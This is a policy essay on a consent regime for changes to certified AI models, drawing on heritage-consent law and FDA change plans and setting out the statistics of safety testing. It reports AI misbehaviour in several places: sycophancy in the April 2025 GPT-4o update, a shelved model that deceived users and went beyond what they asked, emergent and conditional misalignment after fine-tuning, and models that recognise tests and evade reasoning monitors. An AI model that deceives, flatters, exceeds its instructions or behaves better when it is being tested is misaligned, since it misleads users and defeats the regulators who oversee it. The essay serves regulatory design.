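If two versions both get 80% of four-option questions right and always give their chosen answer a probability of 1, E is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. CAPA is then about 0.71 if they choose the same answer 90% of the time, but about 0.13 if they do so 70% of the time, even though both are still 80% accurate.

CAPA needs care as a legal test, because even two identical models can score below perfect agreement. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1, on every question. When it is compared with an identical copy, A and E are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. A regulator could avoid this by counting only each version's chosen answer, which is an option in the study, though Goel and colleagues found that this predicts later behaviour less well. The regulator could also compare the certified version with itself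 first, then measure how far the changed version's score falls below that result.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for general-purpose models because an answer-by-answer comparison depends heavily on the choice of questions. For a safety certificate, this dependence is partly an advantage, because the regulator can choose questions about the particular dangerous subjects it wants to know about.

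### Five small updates

Historic England accepts that an owner can replace one or two broken panes of historic glass like for like without consent, but replacing many more may need it. An owner who replaced two panes every year could end up with none of the old glass. A model can also change gradually through a series of small updates, and much faster than a building.

Suppose consent is needed when the L1 distance is more than 0.5, and the developer makes five updates to Model A, each raising the same capability score by 0.2.

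| Update | Score | Distance from previous version | Distance from certified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous one, no update needs consent, even though the model ends up 1.0 away from the version the regulator tested. The rule therefore has to require comparison with the certified version. Under that rule, the third update needs consent.

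Pacchiardi and colleagues favour L1 partly because it adds up in this way when successive changes go in the same direction or affect different abilities. In this example L∞ would give the same figures, because only one score moves. If each update instead raised a different score by 0.2, L1 would again reach 1.0, but L∞ would stay at 0.2.

Once the regulator approves the third update, that version becomes the certified one and the count restarts at zero. A developer could still change the model a great deal through a series of approvals, but someone outside the company would have examined each update. The regulator should keep the January scores on file so that it can measure the total change.

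### Abilities and tendencies

A capability profile records what a model can do but omits what it tends to do, which is the source of much of the danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this for future work.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on Betley's insecure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93 out of 100 to 42, while a copy trained on secure code stayed at 94. None of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Only 228 of its questions were used, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points, but not one as large as the fall in alignment. A consent trigger based on MMLU would probably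 have treated all four models as unaltered, much as a check of colour alone would pass the paint that traps moisture.

Adding a refusal score to the same total would not be enough. Suppose an altered version of Model A refuses 70% of harmful requests, down from 98%, and is otherwise unchanged. Its refusal score, as a fraction, has moved by 0.28, which is still under the limit of 0.5. Each safety property therefore needs its own limit. A single overall misalignment score would also hide differences in how models misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) tested eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

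The tests also have to cover the kinds of request where misalignment is likely to appear. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on a different subject than to a different task on the same subject. A model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary. If the software company trained its version of Model A to advise clients on legal documents, the tests should include requests for advice on other subjects.

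The effects of a change can also depend on the context in which the model is tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was made misaligned by training on insecure code, then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A developer could sincerely describe the second round of training as a repair, and a regulator that used only the standard questions would agree.

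### A trigger for Model A

The best trigger for consent is probably a combination of lists for the clear cases and measurement for the rest, much like Historic England's three groups. A developer would always need consent to train the model with more than a set amount of computation, add a tool that can act outside the conversation, loosen a filter, or make any change meant to alter what the model refuses. Exact copies and anything the certificate excludes would never need consent. For any other change, the developer would run a fixed set of screening tests before deploying the altered version, and would need consent if any certified safety property had moved too far from its January value.

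| Change to Model A | Over 10²⁶ operations? | New weights? | Would a capability profile reveal it? | Combined trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February fine-tune to refuse fewer harmless requests | No | Yes | Probably not | Consent, because it is meant to alter refusals |
| April rewrite of the system prompt | No | No | Probably not | Consent if the screening tests find a large enough shift |
| May code-running tool | No | No | Only with the tool connected | Consent |
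| Legal version, made outside an approved service | No | Yes | Perhaps, on legal tasks | Consent if the screening tests find a large enough shift |
| More training, using 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | Probably | Consent |
| Same files on a similar server | No | No | No | No consent |

The limits can't be too tight, because a model's test scores vary a little even when nobody has changed it. Suppose Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the tests use 1,000 independent requests each time. The standard error of the difference between two such tests is

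√(2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0063,

so a gap of up to about 1.2 percentage points could easily be chance. A limit of half a point would send the developer to the regulator over nothing, again and again. To measure a shift that small, each test would need about 6,000 requests. That is cheap for a frontier developer but perhaps not for the software company, which might sensibly ask the regulator for a certificate instead.

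## How an application is tested and decided

English councils decide whether to allow a change to a listed building by weighing the harm to the building against the benefit to the public. Much of that method would suit a rule for changes to certified AI models, but the evidence is harder to get, because a regulator may need thousands of test questions to find out how a fine-tune has changed a model.

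### A lift shaft in a listed mill

Suppose the owner of an empty Grade II cotton mill wants to convert it into flats, which means cutting a lift shaft through timber floors from the 1820s. Historic England advises owners to follow seven steps in order. The owner first studies the mill's history and construction, then works out which parts give it its special interest, and only then has the architect design the flats around those parts. Next, the owner identifies any harm the design would still do, looks for alternatives that would avoid or reduce it, and justifies what is left. If the council allows something important to be lost, the last step is to record it and archive the record.

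The order matters because an owner who begins with a finished design has little reason to look for alternatives. Here the architect might find a bay where an earlier owner replaced the floor in the 1950s, and put the lift there.

The application must describe what is significant about the mill, in detail proportionate to the likely impact. A few paragraphs may be enough for a minor change. Since August 2026 the owner has also had to classify the change's effect. Turley's *What the NPPF 2026 means for heritage decision making* (2026), a planning consultancy's account of the new national policy, lists the options as a positive effect, no effect, harm or total loss. The owner must also state the degree of any harm. The new policy drops the category of "less than substantial harm", which covered a very wide range of damage.

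The council checks that the application is complete and consults everyone it is required to. Its conservation officer, a specialist in historic buildings, normally gives advice. Planning officers decide most cases, and a committee of councillors decides the contentious ones.

### How much weight harm gets

Section 16 of the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990* requires the council to have "special regard to the desirability of preserving the building", its setting and its features of special interest.

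The "special regard" duty also applies to planning permission, under section 66 of the Act, and a 2014 Court of Appeal case shows how much it can matter. A planning inspector had allowed four wind turbines near Lyveden New Bield, an unfinished Elizabethan lodge in Northamptonshire. The inspector thought that the harm to the lodge's setting was less than substantial and that the renewable energy outweighed it. The court agreed with a lower court that the permission could not stand, because the inspector should have given the harm "considerable importance and weight" instead of treating it as one factor among many.

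National policy used to tell councils to give "great weight" to conserving a listed building, which the courts treated as equivalent to special regard. The August 2026 policy changed this to "substantial weight". IHBC, the professional institute for conservation specialists, objected to the change when the policy was in draft. It argued that people understood "great" to mean the greatest weight available, and that if housing and the economy also got "substantial" weight, they could cancel out a duty Parliament had imposed.

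The government replied in its *National Planning Policy Framework consultation government response* that the new wording does not reduce protection. It also added a paragraph under which any harm to a listed building is a matter of "considerable importance and weight", the phrase from the 2014 case. Turley notes that the policy now expressly leaves the statutory duties in place. That probably answers the objection in law, but an officer who has to weigh one "substantial" against another may still find the policy less helpful in practice than it was. An AI statute should itself set the weight given to safety, so that a later policy document can't reduce it.

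Only public benefits can be weighed against the harm. The mill owner's profit does not count, but new homes might, and so might a lasting use for a building that would otherwise decay. Millhouse (2026), in *Heritage, public benefit and the new NPPF*, thinks the new policy recognises long-term reuse more explicitly than the old one.

### Conditions and appeals

The council can refuse consent or grant it, with or without conditions. According to IHBC's *Standard Conditions, Reasons and Informatives for Listed Building Consent*, conditions should be necessary, relevant, enforceable, precise and reasonable. For the mill, the council might require temporary supports under the floors, a photographic record of the timbers before anyone cuts them, and later approval of the lift doors.

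Conditions should not make up for a weak application. Historic England warns that the council must understand the extent, method and materials of the work before it consents. Some roofing slates, for instance, are no longer available. If the council leaves the choice of slate to a later condition, the owner may discover halfway through the job that the only substitute would do more harm than anyone expected.

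An owner can appeal against a refusal or a condition, and a planning inspector usually decides the appeal. The inspector considers the application afresh and can change any part of the council's decision, even a part the owner was happy with. The owner can also argue that the building has no special interest and should come off the list. Neighbours and amenity societies can't appeal against a consent. They can only ask a court to review whether the council acted lawfully.

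### A test for changes to Model A

The corresponding clause for AI could read:

The regulator may grant consent, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It must have special regard to maintaining each certified safety property. It must refuse consent if any safety property of the altered version would be below the minimum in the certificate. Otherwise, it may allow a safety property to weaken only if the applicant shows that the benefit to the public clearly outweighs the added risk, and that no reasonable alternative would bring the same benefit with less risk.

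Paragraph (2) protects the safety properties, not the January version itself, so a developer that replaced every weight in Model A but kept every safety property intact would have no harm to justify.

Paragraph (3) has no equivalent in heritage law, where a large enough benefit can justify demolishing a Grade I building. The loss of one building is serious but limited. If a model starts giving useful help with biological weapons, the harm has no obvious limit, and the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. A minimum standard stops the regulator from trading that risk against convenience. The standard will sometimes block a worthwhile change that falls just below it, but the regulator could then revise it openly for every developer.

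Paragraph (4) would require the developer to look for alternatives, as the mill owner must. For instance, stopping a fine-tune early often prevented emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, so a developer that had not tried this could hardly call the remaining risk unavoidable.

Suppose the February fine-tune cuts wrongful refusals from 4% to 2% on 50 million harmless requests a week, which gives people a million more useful answers. It also raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2% on 100,000 harmful requests, which adds 1,000 harmful answers a week. The regulator can't decide from those totals, because consent looks reasonable if the 1,000 answers are offensive jokes but not if they are working malware. The developer therefore has to report results separately for each kind of harm, and should say whether the change improves, weakens (and by how much), removes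 or doesn't affect each safety property.

| Change to Model A | Added risk | Public benefit | Conditions that could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February fine-tune | More answers to harmful requests | Fewer refusals of harmless requests | A separate filter for weapons and malware; monthly reports on harmful answers |
| May code-running tool | The model can carry out an attack as well as describe one | Users can check calculations and build software | A sealed environment with no network connection; a log of every run |
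| Legal version | Weaker refusals, or bad advice on other subjects | Cheaper legal help | Use for legal questions only; an adviser on call for high-stakes cases |

IHBC's five tests for conditions carry over well to AI models. A condition that "the developer must operate the tool responsibly" is too vague to enforce, but an inspector can check whether a tool has a network connection. The warning about slates also applies, so a regulator should not grant consent on condition that the developer completes the safety tests later, because it needs the results to know what it is consenting to.

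Appeals could go to a tribunal that includes technical experts and can order new tests. The certified version would stay on sale during the appeal. Under the English system, only applicants can appeal, so a regulator that dislikes being overturned is safer granting consent. To offset some of this bias, a drafter may want to let the official testing body appeal any consent granted against its advice.

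### How many questions to ask

A good frontier model rarely gives harmful answers to straightforward requests, so a regulator has to ask a lot of questions to notice that the rate has changed. If the true rates for the two versions are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent test prompts. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², and it reflects two conventional choices. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there isn't one (5% two-sided significance).

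Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per version, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. The number of prompts needed grows roughly tenfold each time the rates fall tenfold, so detecting a rise from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000 would take more than two million.

These numbers are minimums. Test writers often word one idea in many ways, and a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the others. If the 2,300 prompts are really 230 ideas with ten wordings each, and the correlation between answers to the same idea is 0.3, the number required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 8,500. Marking errors also raise the number required. If the AI model that marks the answers wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the test needs about 3,900 prompts per version, even if the prompts are fully independent.

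Asking a model 8,500 short questions takes little work, but testing the May tool takes more because each test is a task with many steps. If an expert took 20 minutes to mark each attempt, marking 2,300 attempts by each version would take over 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person.

The statute also has to specify who loses if there is too little evidence. Suppose the developer tests each version on only 200 prompts and gets two harmful answers from the old version and four from the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, and the developer might present this as proof that nothing has changed, but a test that small would detect a real doubling from 1% to 2% no more than about one time in eight. The developer should instead have to show that any increase is smaller than a stated margin, so that it gains nothing by testing less. With 200 prompts, the data are compatible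 with an increase of up to about 3.4 percentage points, so an application with a one-point margin would fail.

No practical number of random prompts is enough to test for the rarest and worst harms. A regulator would also need red-teamers, who spend days or weeks trying to make the model cause a specific, severe harm. Their results do not produce a simple failure rate, but one success by a skilled attacker can be better evidence than 20,000 refusals.

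### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no test for the fault in its best-known bad update, so testing with more prompts would not have caught it. The company describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

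OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

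OpenAI's automated tests of the new version's behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and none of them formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and it launched the new version.

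By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch in future, even if it could not measure them perfectly.

A consent rule might not have done better. If Model A's certificate had no measure of sycophancy, the screening tests would have missed it, and the update might never have reached the regulator. But the episode suggests that when an update does need consent, the developer should test the finished combination, because testing each component separately would have given false reassurance here. The developer should also submit every tester's written comments, including the vague ones.

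A comment like "slightly off" is harder for the regulator to handle. Conservation officers routinely make trained judgements, but they have to give reasons that an inspector can examine. A refusal based only on a feeling would probably fail on appeal, and perhaps it should. A sensible compromise is to let an unexplained worry trigger more testing. Ordinary users noticed the sycophancy quickly, so two or three days of targeted questions might well have exposed it.

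Under the proposed rule, giving a new version to even a small number of users, as OpenAI did in its A/B test, counts as putting it into use. Trials like this are valuable, so the regulator should be able to consent to one separately, with a cap on the number of users and an end date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and abandoned versions

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on the day of the report. The model would have appeared in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of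 deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking first.

Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had mostly tracked behaviours such as deception without letting them block a launch. Its decision to refuse GPT-6.1 is evidence that a developer can reject its own change at some commercial cost, and a supporter of self-approval could fairly cite it. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided the result. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders could not be sure that the new model met the standard GPT-6.1 had failed, because they did not know exactly what that standard was. A regulator with published limits could have told them whether the new model passed.

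Abandoned versions also affect how a regulator should read the tests on the version it finally receives. Suppose the rule lets a version through unless a test with 80% power finds a significant increase. A version whose harmful answers have doubled will then pass about 20% of the time by luck. If the developer makes five such versions, tests each one afresh and submits the first to pass, the chance that at least one gets through is

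1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A team that keeps fixing and retesting will do this naturally, without anyone cheating. The developer should therefore submit the results for abandoned versions with its application. The regulator should also run its own final test, using prompts the developer has never seen.

### Models that recognise tests

Fresh prompts will not help if the model can detect that they are a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes both findings.

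A model that recognises a test may not behave better during it, but if it does, the results can mislead the regulator. Suppose Model A gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in ordinary use, recognises 10% of test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its measured rate is 0.9%. An altered version gives harmful answers 2% of the time but recognises 60% of test prompts, so its measured rate is 0.8%. The regulator would conclude that the altered version was slightly safer, although it gives harmful answers twice as often in ordinary use. Using more test prompts would make the regulator more confident in this wrong conclusion.

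The developer should report in its application how often each version seems to recognise that it is being tested. The usual evidence is a comment in the model's written reasoning that a request looks artificial, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. More realistic tests should help, and the developer could build some from real conversations after removing personal details. The regulator could then compare the results with those from a small consented trial. If a version behaved much worse in the trial than in the tests, the regulator should discount the tests, including those for harms too dangerous to study in a trial.

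### Who would judge the evidence

A conservation officer can inspect the mill's floor in person. Officers usually have training in architecture, planning or building history, and they can draw on decades of decisions and appeals about similar buildings. They disagree about taste and about how much change a building can take, but seldom about whether the work will remove the floor.

AI evaluators have less to rely on than conservation officers do. They write test questions, build simulated tasks, try to defeat safeguards and analyse the results. This takes skill, but the field is young. A test that was informative last year may be useless now, and evaluators can't consult decades of past decisions. An evaluator who predicts that a rare harm won't happen may not learn for years whether the prediction was right. The regulator should publish its decisions with as much of the reasoning as security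 allows, partly so that its own staff can build up the kind of precedents that conservation officers already have.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the same official sets the standard for covered models and applies it, and that nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do the testing as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

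These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so Liu considers the extra cost manageable. Their agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. This is a strong argument for using them, since a private evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please developers. The centres' cybersecurity experience would suit the May tool well but would help less with a change like the GPT-4o update, for which the regulator would also want psychologists and clinicians who could recognise harmful conversations.

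In Britain the AI Security Institute could do most of the testing. Whoever does it, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to question the testers. IHBC's *Guidance Note for LPAs in England on Consulting the National Amenity Societies* (2025) tells councils to form their own opinion of an application and not to substitute the societies' comments for it. It also warns that councils that give too little weight to specialist advice risk criticism on appeal. Many of the people best qualified to work for the regulator now work for developers and earn more than a public body is likely to pay. The regulator will probably have to hire some of them anyway, and should keep them off their former employer's applications for a year or two.

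Somebody should also check the regulator's work. Historic England's *HERITAGE IN PLANNING DECISIONS* examined 318 planning applications, one from almost every authority in England, and assessed how well applicants, heritage advisers, planning officers and councillors had each applied the policies meant for them. An outside panel could review a sample of AI consents in the same way every year. Unlike the English researchers, it could also rerun the original tests on the stored model versions to see whether it got the same results.

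## Waiting times, advance permission and urgent changes

An English council has eight weeks to decide an application for listed-building consent, and often takes longer. If an AI developer released four models in seven weeks, the fourth would be out before an eight-week decision on the first was due, even if some were new models needing their own certificates rather than changes to an old one. A consent rule for AI will need quicker decisions and far fewer applications.

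### The eight-week target

Historic England reports that councils made 77% of listed-building decisions on time in 2023/24, compared with 86% of all planning decisions. The listed-building figure ranged from 67% in London to 84% in the South East. But a decision counts as "on time" if it meets any later date that the council and the applicant have agreed.

Legard (2023), in *Heritage-Related Planning Determinations*, examined 80 applications handled by eight authorities over four weeks in 2022, and separated decisions that met the original deadline from those that met only an extended one. Under the official definition, which counts both as on time, the figure was 77%. Councils decided only 41% within eight weeks, down from 71% in a similar sample from 2016. The median wait was 9.6 weeks, but the mean was 15.6 because applications that missed the deadline often missed it by a long way. External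 decoration took 7.7 weeks on average, while the few substantial building extensions took 29.5. In every case where Legard could find the correspondence, the council had asked for more time.

That sample is small, and things may have improved since. The Wrenn Report's *Stats & Indices* (2026), a private website that covers the whole UK, gives a median of 53 days for the three months to May 2026, with about 60% of decisions on time, but does not explain how it calculates these figures. Ordinary planning has the same gap between the two measures. According to *Planning applications in England* (2026), a government statistical release, councils decided 90% of "other" applications, which include house extensions, within eight weeks or a longer agreed period in January to March 2026, but only 56% within eight weeks.

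In a survey by Historic Houses (2025), an owners' association, 84% of respondents reported delays with listed-building applications, though owners with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Smith reports that councils have lost over a third of their conservation officers since 2008, which probably explains much of the delay.

An owner whose council misses the deadline does not get consent automatically. The owner can appeal as if the council had refused, free of charge and within six months of the date the decision was due, according to the government's guide, *Appeal against a listed building consent decision*. An AI statute should copy both rules, because automatic approval would recreate the pre-1968 problem, when demolition could go ahead if the council did nothing. But a right of appeal is little use to an AI developer if the appeal takes months, so the tribunal should be able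 to order a decision within days. The regulator should also publish how often it meets its original deadline, without counting extensions.

### A queue for Model A

Suppose Model A's developer makes a change every two weeks, each change needs consent, and the regulator takes exactly eight weeks to decide. The number of pending applications is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the wait:

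½ per week × 8 weeks = 4.

The developer submits versions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6. To keep working while it waits, it builds each version on the one before. In week 8 the regulator rejects version 1 because its fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals of requests about weapons. The other three versions contain the same fine-tuning, so the developer has to remove it, rebuild and retest them, and start another eight-week wait.

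Slower decisions make each refusal more expensive. If the regulator refuses a fraction r of applications, the developer gets 1/r − 1 consents, on average, between one refusal and the next. With n applications pending, each refusal costs it n versions. The share of its versions that win approval is therefore

(1/r − 1) / (1/r − 1 + n).

English councils refuse about 8% of listed-building applications. At that rate the developer would get 11.5 consents between refusals.

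| Time to decide | Applications pending | Share of versions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 92% |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 85% |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 74% |
| 16 weeks | 8 | 59% |

The last row is close to the average wait Legard found. The figures are only rough, because the calculation assumes that refusals are independent and that the developer starts again immediately after each one. They also leave out the harm from delaying every approved version, including any that would make the model safer.

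The developer could instead build each version directly on the certified model, so that refusing one would not affect the other three. But it wants to offer one model with all the changes, and that merged version would need its own application. Changes that look good alone can cause problems together, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The developer could also save up four changes and submit them together. Only one application would then be pending, but the first change would wait 14 weeks, and one bad change could get the other three refused too.

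Faster decisions would help, but thorough testing takes time. The larger saving comes from not requiring a separate application for every routine change.

### Heritage partnership agreements

Some owners of listed buildings do the same work repeatedly. A university, for example, may replace the same kind of window in several blocks of a large listed campus. Since 2013 the law has allowed such an owner to make a heritage partnership agreement with the council. The agreement itself grants listed-building consent for specified future alterations or extensions, but it cannot cover demolition.

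Historic England's *Setting up a Listed Building Heritage Partnership Agreement* (2025) recommends starting with previous years' applications to identify work that is likely to recur. The council must then publish its reasons, including an assessment of the likely effect on the building's special interest, and allow at least 28 days for comments. It has the same duty of special regard as it does for an ordinary application and can attach conditions. The agreement must be in writing and provide for regular reviews, changes to its terms and termination.

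The law sets no time limit on an agreement. Historic England suggests no more than 25 years, because repair methods and ideas about what deserves protection change. When an agreement expires, the owner loses consent for any work that has not begun. If the council ends or changes an agreement early, it may in rare cases owe compensation for work the owner has had to abandon.

One early agreement covers Stow Maries, a First World War aerodrome in Essex. In Historic England's case study, the chair of the trust that runs it welcomed having fewer repetitive applications to make. Nobody appears to publish a national count of agreements, so it is hard to tell how widely owners use them.

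An agreement of this kind could cover one developer's routine updates to Model A. A term of twenty-five years would be far too long for a frontier model, and one year seems closer to right.

### Local and national consent orders

A consent order permits a type of work on every building it covers, and owners don't have to sign anything. Councils make local orders and the Secretary of State makes national ones. According to Smith's article in Context, nine local orders were in operation across England in June 2026, thirteen years after Parliament created the power to make them.

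A local listed building consent order gives permission in advance for specified work. The best established is at Port Sunlight, a village on Merseyside, where owners of Grade II houses have been able to replace badly decayed rear windows, doors and yard gates under the order since 2015. An owner notifies the council, which decides within 28 days whether the order covers the work. Smith reports fewer repetitive applications and less unauthorised work, probably because owners now have clear instructions to follow. In 2025 the council extended the order for another 15 years and added some double glazing to the permitted work.

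Kensington and Chelsea has gone further. Smith describes a 2022 order for solar panels and another, in force since March 2026, that allows double glazing in standard types of sash window in three conservation areas. The owner must first show that the existing glass is not historic, hand-blown glass, the one feature that the standard work could destroy.

No national listed building consent order is in force, but one is being piloted for the Canal & River Trust, a charity that looks after 2,474 listed buildings in England, mostly structures such as locks and bridges. Crowe (2026), in *Piloting a national listed building consent order*, traces the pilot to a 2011 attempt to write a partnership agreement for listed locks and bridges. Between April 2020 and February 2026, the trust got consent for works to 36 bridges and 72 locks, and councils confirmed that works to another 82 bridges and 143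 locks needed no consent. The trust deals with about 80 councils, which disagree about when it must apply. Crowe gives the example of lock gates, which are usually only about 25 years old. Some councils let the trust replace them freely, while others require a full application.

The draft order would let the Canal & River Trust carry out specified types of repair and alteration with approval from its own heritage advisers. A table in Historic England's 2018 consultation draft shows which works the order would permit and which would still need an application. According to the trust's website, it would have to agree its methods with Historic England before starting. The trust would publish a register of works and an annual report, and the government would review the order within three years.

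These safeguards are sensible, but Crowe notes that the trust has been working on the order for almost 14 years and that both Houses of Parliament still have to approve it. An AI statute should let the regulator make such orders itself, after consultation. Otherwise the models an order covers may be out of use long before anyone can rely on it.

Consent orders work well for canal locks because a competent mason's repair has predictable results. A description of a fine-tune gives much less assurance about the result. Permission to change an AI model therefore has to specify both the change the developer may make and the tests the altered model must pass.

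### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already grants advance permission for changes to medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the most common kind of clearance, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

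The FDA asks for three documents in its guidance on plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024. As a hypothetical example, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans and finds 90% of cases.

The first document describes the planned changes. The manufacturer might propose retraining the program on more scans so that it finds more bleeds, and extending it to a second make of scanner. The guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the plan could not make the program look for tumours instead.

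The second document is the modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers:

- how the manufacturer will collect and label new scans, and keep the test scans separate from the training ones;
- which parts of the program it will retrain, and what will prompt it to do so;
- how it will test the result, and the acceptance criteria the new version must meet;
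- how it will deliver the update, tell users what has changed and monitor the program afterwards.

The third is an impact assessment. It compares the device before and after each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and covers how the changes might affect one another if the manufacturer makes them all.

The manufacturer must fix the acceptance criteria before it knows the results. Suppose the plan requires 95% confidence that the new version finds at least 88% of bleeds. The manufacturer tests the retrained program on 1,000 scans that show bleeding, and the program detects 91% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.2% to 92.8%, so the new version passes. With the same detection rate on only 100 scans, the interval would have started at about 85.4%, and the version would have failed. A real plan would also limit false alarms and might set separate criteria for particular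 patient groups.

If the new version fails, the manufacturer should, under the guidance, record the failure and not release that version. The existing version stays in use. The manufacturer can try again within the protocol, but it cannot lower the criterion to 85%, because changing the plan generally needs new FDA authorisation. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would break federal law, just as releasing one without a plan would.

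The FDA approves the method, and the manufacturer judges its own test results, keeping records that inspectors can ask to see. This saves most of the delay because the FDA does not check each result before release, but a manufacturer that keeps retraining and retesting could eventually pass by luck. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test scans for each one.

The FDA has authorised well over a thousand AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority appear to have a plan. Many of the devices predate the 2022 law. Some manufacturers may also find it easier to apply again than to predict what they will want to change. If so, advance permission might not clear most of the queue.

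### Planned changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act has an exemption with the same purpose. It covers changes to a high-risk system if the provider planned them in the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 43(4) expressly applies this to systems that keep learning after they reach the market. CERRE adds that performance must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

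The FDA has to agree to every plan, whereas under the EU exemption the provider assesses its own system for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, and so writes its own exemption. The Act also doesn't require a protocol as specific as the FDA's, although guidance might call for one. The exemption has no track record because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

### Can anyone bound a fine-tune in advance?

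The exemption covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues considered extending the idea to general-purpose models. Before release, the developer would work out the maximum change in the model's behaviour that a given amount of fine-tuning could cause, and put safeguards in place for that much change. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon. Deep learning, the method behind all frontier models, generally offers no guarantee that anyone can predict the effect of new training data before seeing the data.

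The evidence on emergent misalignment supports them. But an FDA plan does not depend on predicting what retraining will do. The manufacturer of the brain-scan program finds out by testing the retrained version before any hospital uses it. Model A's developer could do the same. The regulator would approve the tests and limits in advance, and a fine-tune that went wrong would stay on the developer's servers.

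This seems the right answer to the objection, with two limits. First, the brain-scan program does only one thing, so a test of how well it finds bleeds covers nearly everything that matters. Model A can go wrong on subjects unrelated to the fine-tune, so every update has to pass the full set of safety tests, including those for harms the developer sees no reason to expect. Second, if a model learns continuously while people use it, nobody can test each change before release, so its developer would have to collect the learning into separate versions and test each one first.

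Before granting advance permission, a regulator would also want to know how often the planned fine-tune fails. Checking a single result shows whether that version is fit to release, but Choi and colleagues, who ran each of their set-ups 59 times, distinguish this from the failure rate, which shows whether the set-up is worth relying on. A customer whose model comes from a set-up that fails one time in five could easily see one version pass and never suspect the problem.

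If none of N independent runs fails, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If 59 training runs all finish without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is just under 5%. After ten such runs, it is still about 26%. Fifty-nine runs may be affordable for a small fine-tune, but not for a large one. Developers rarely collect this evidence. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models, and none of it reported how often training failed.

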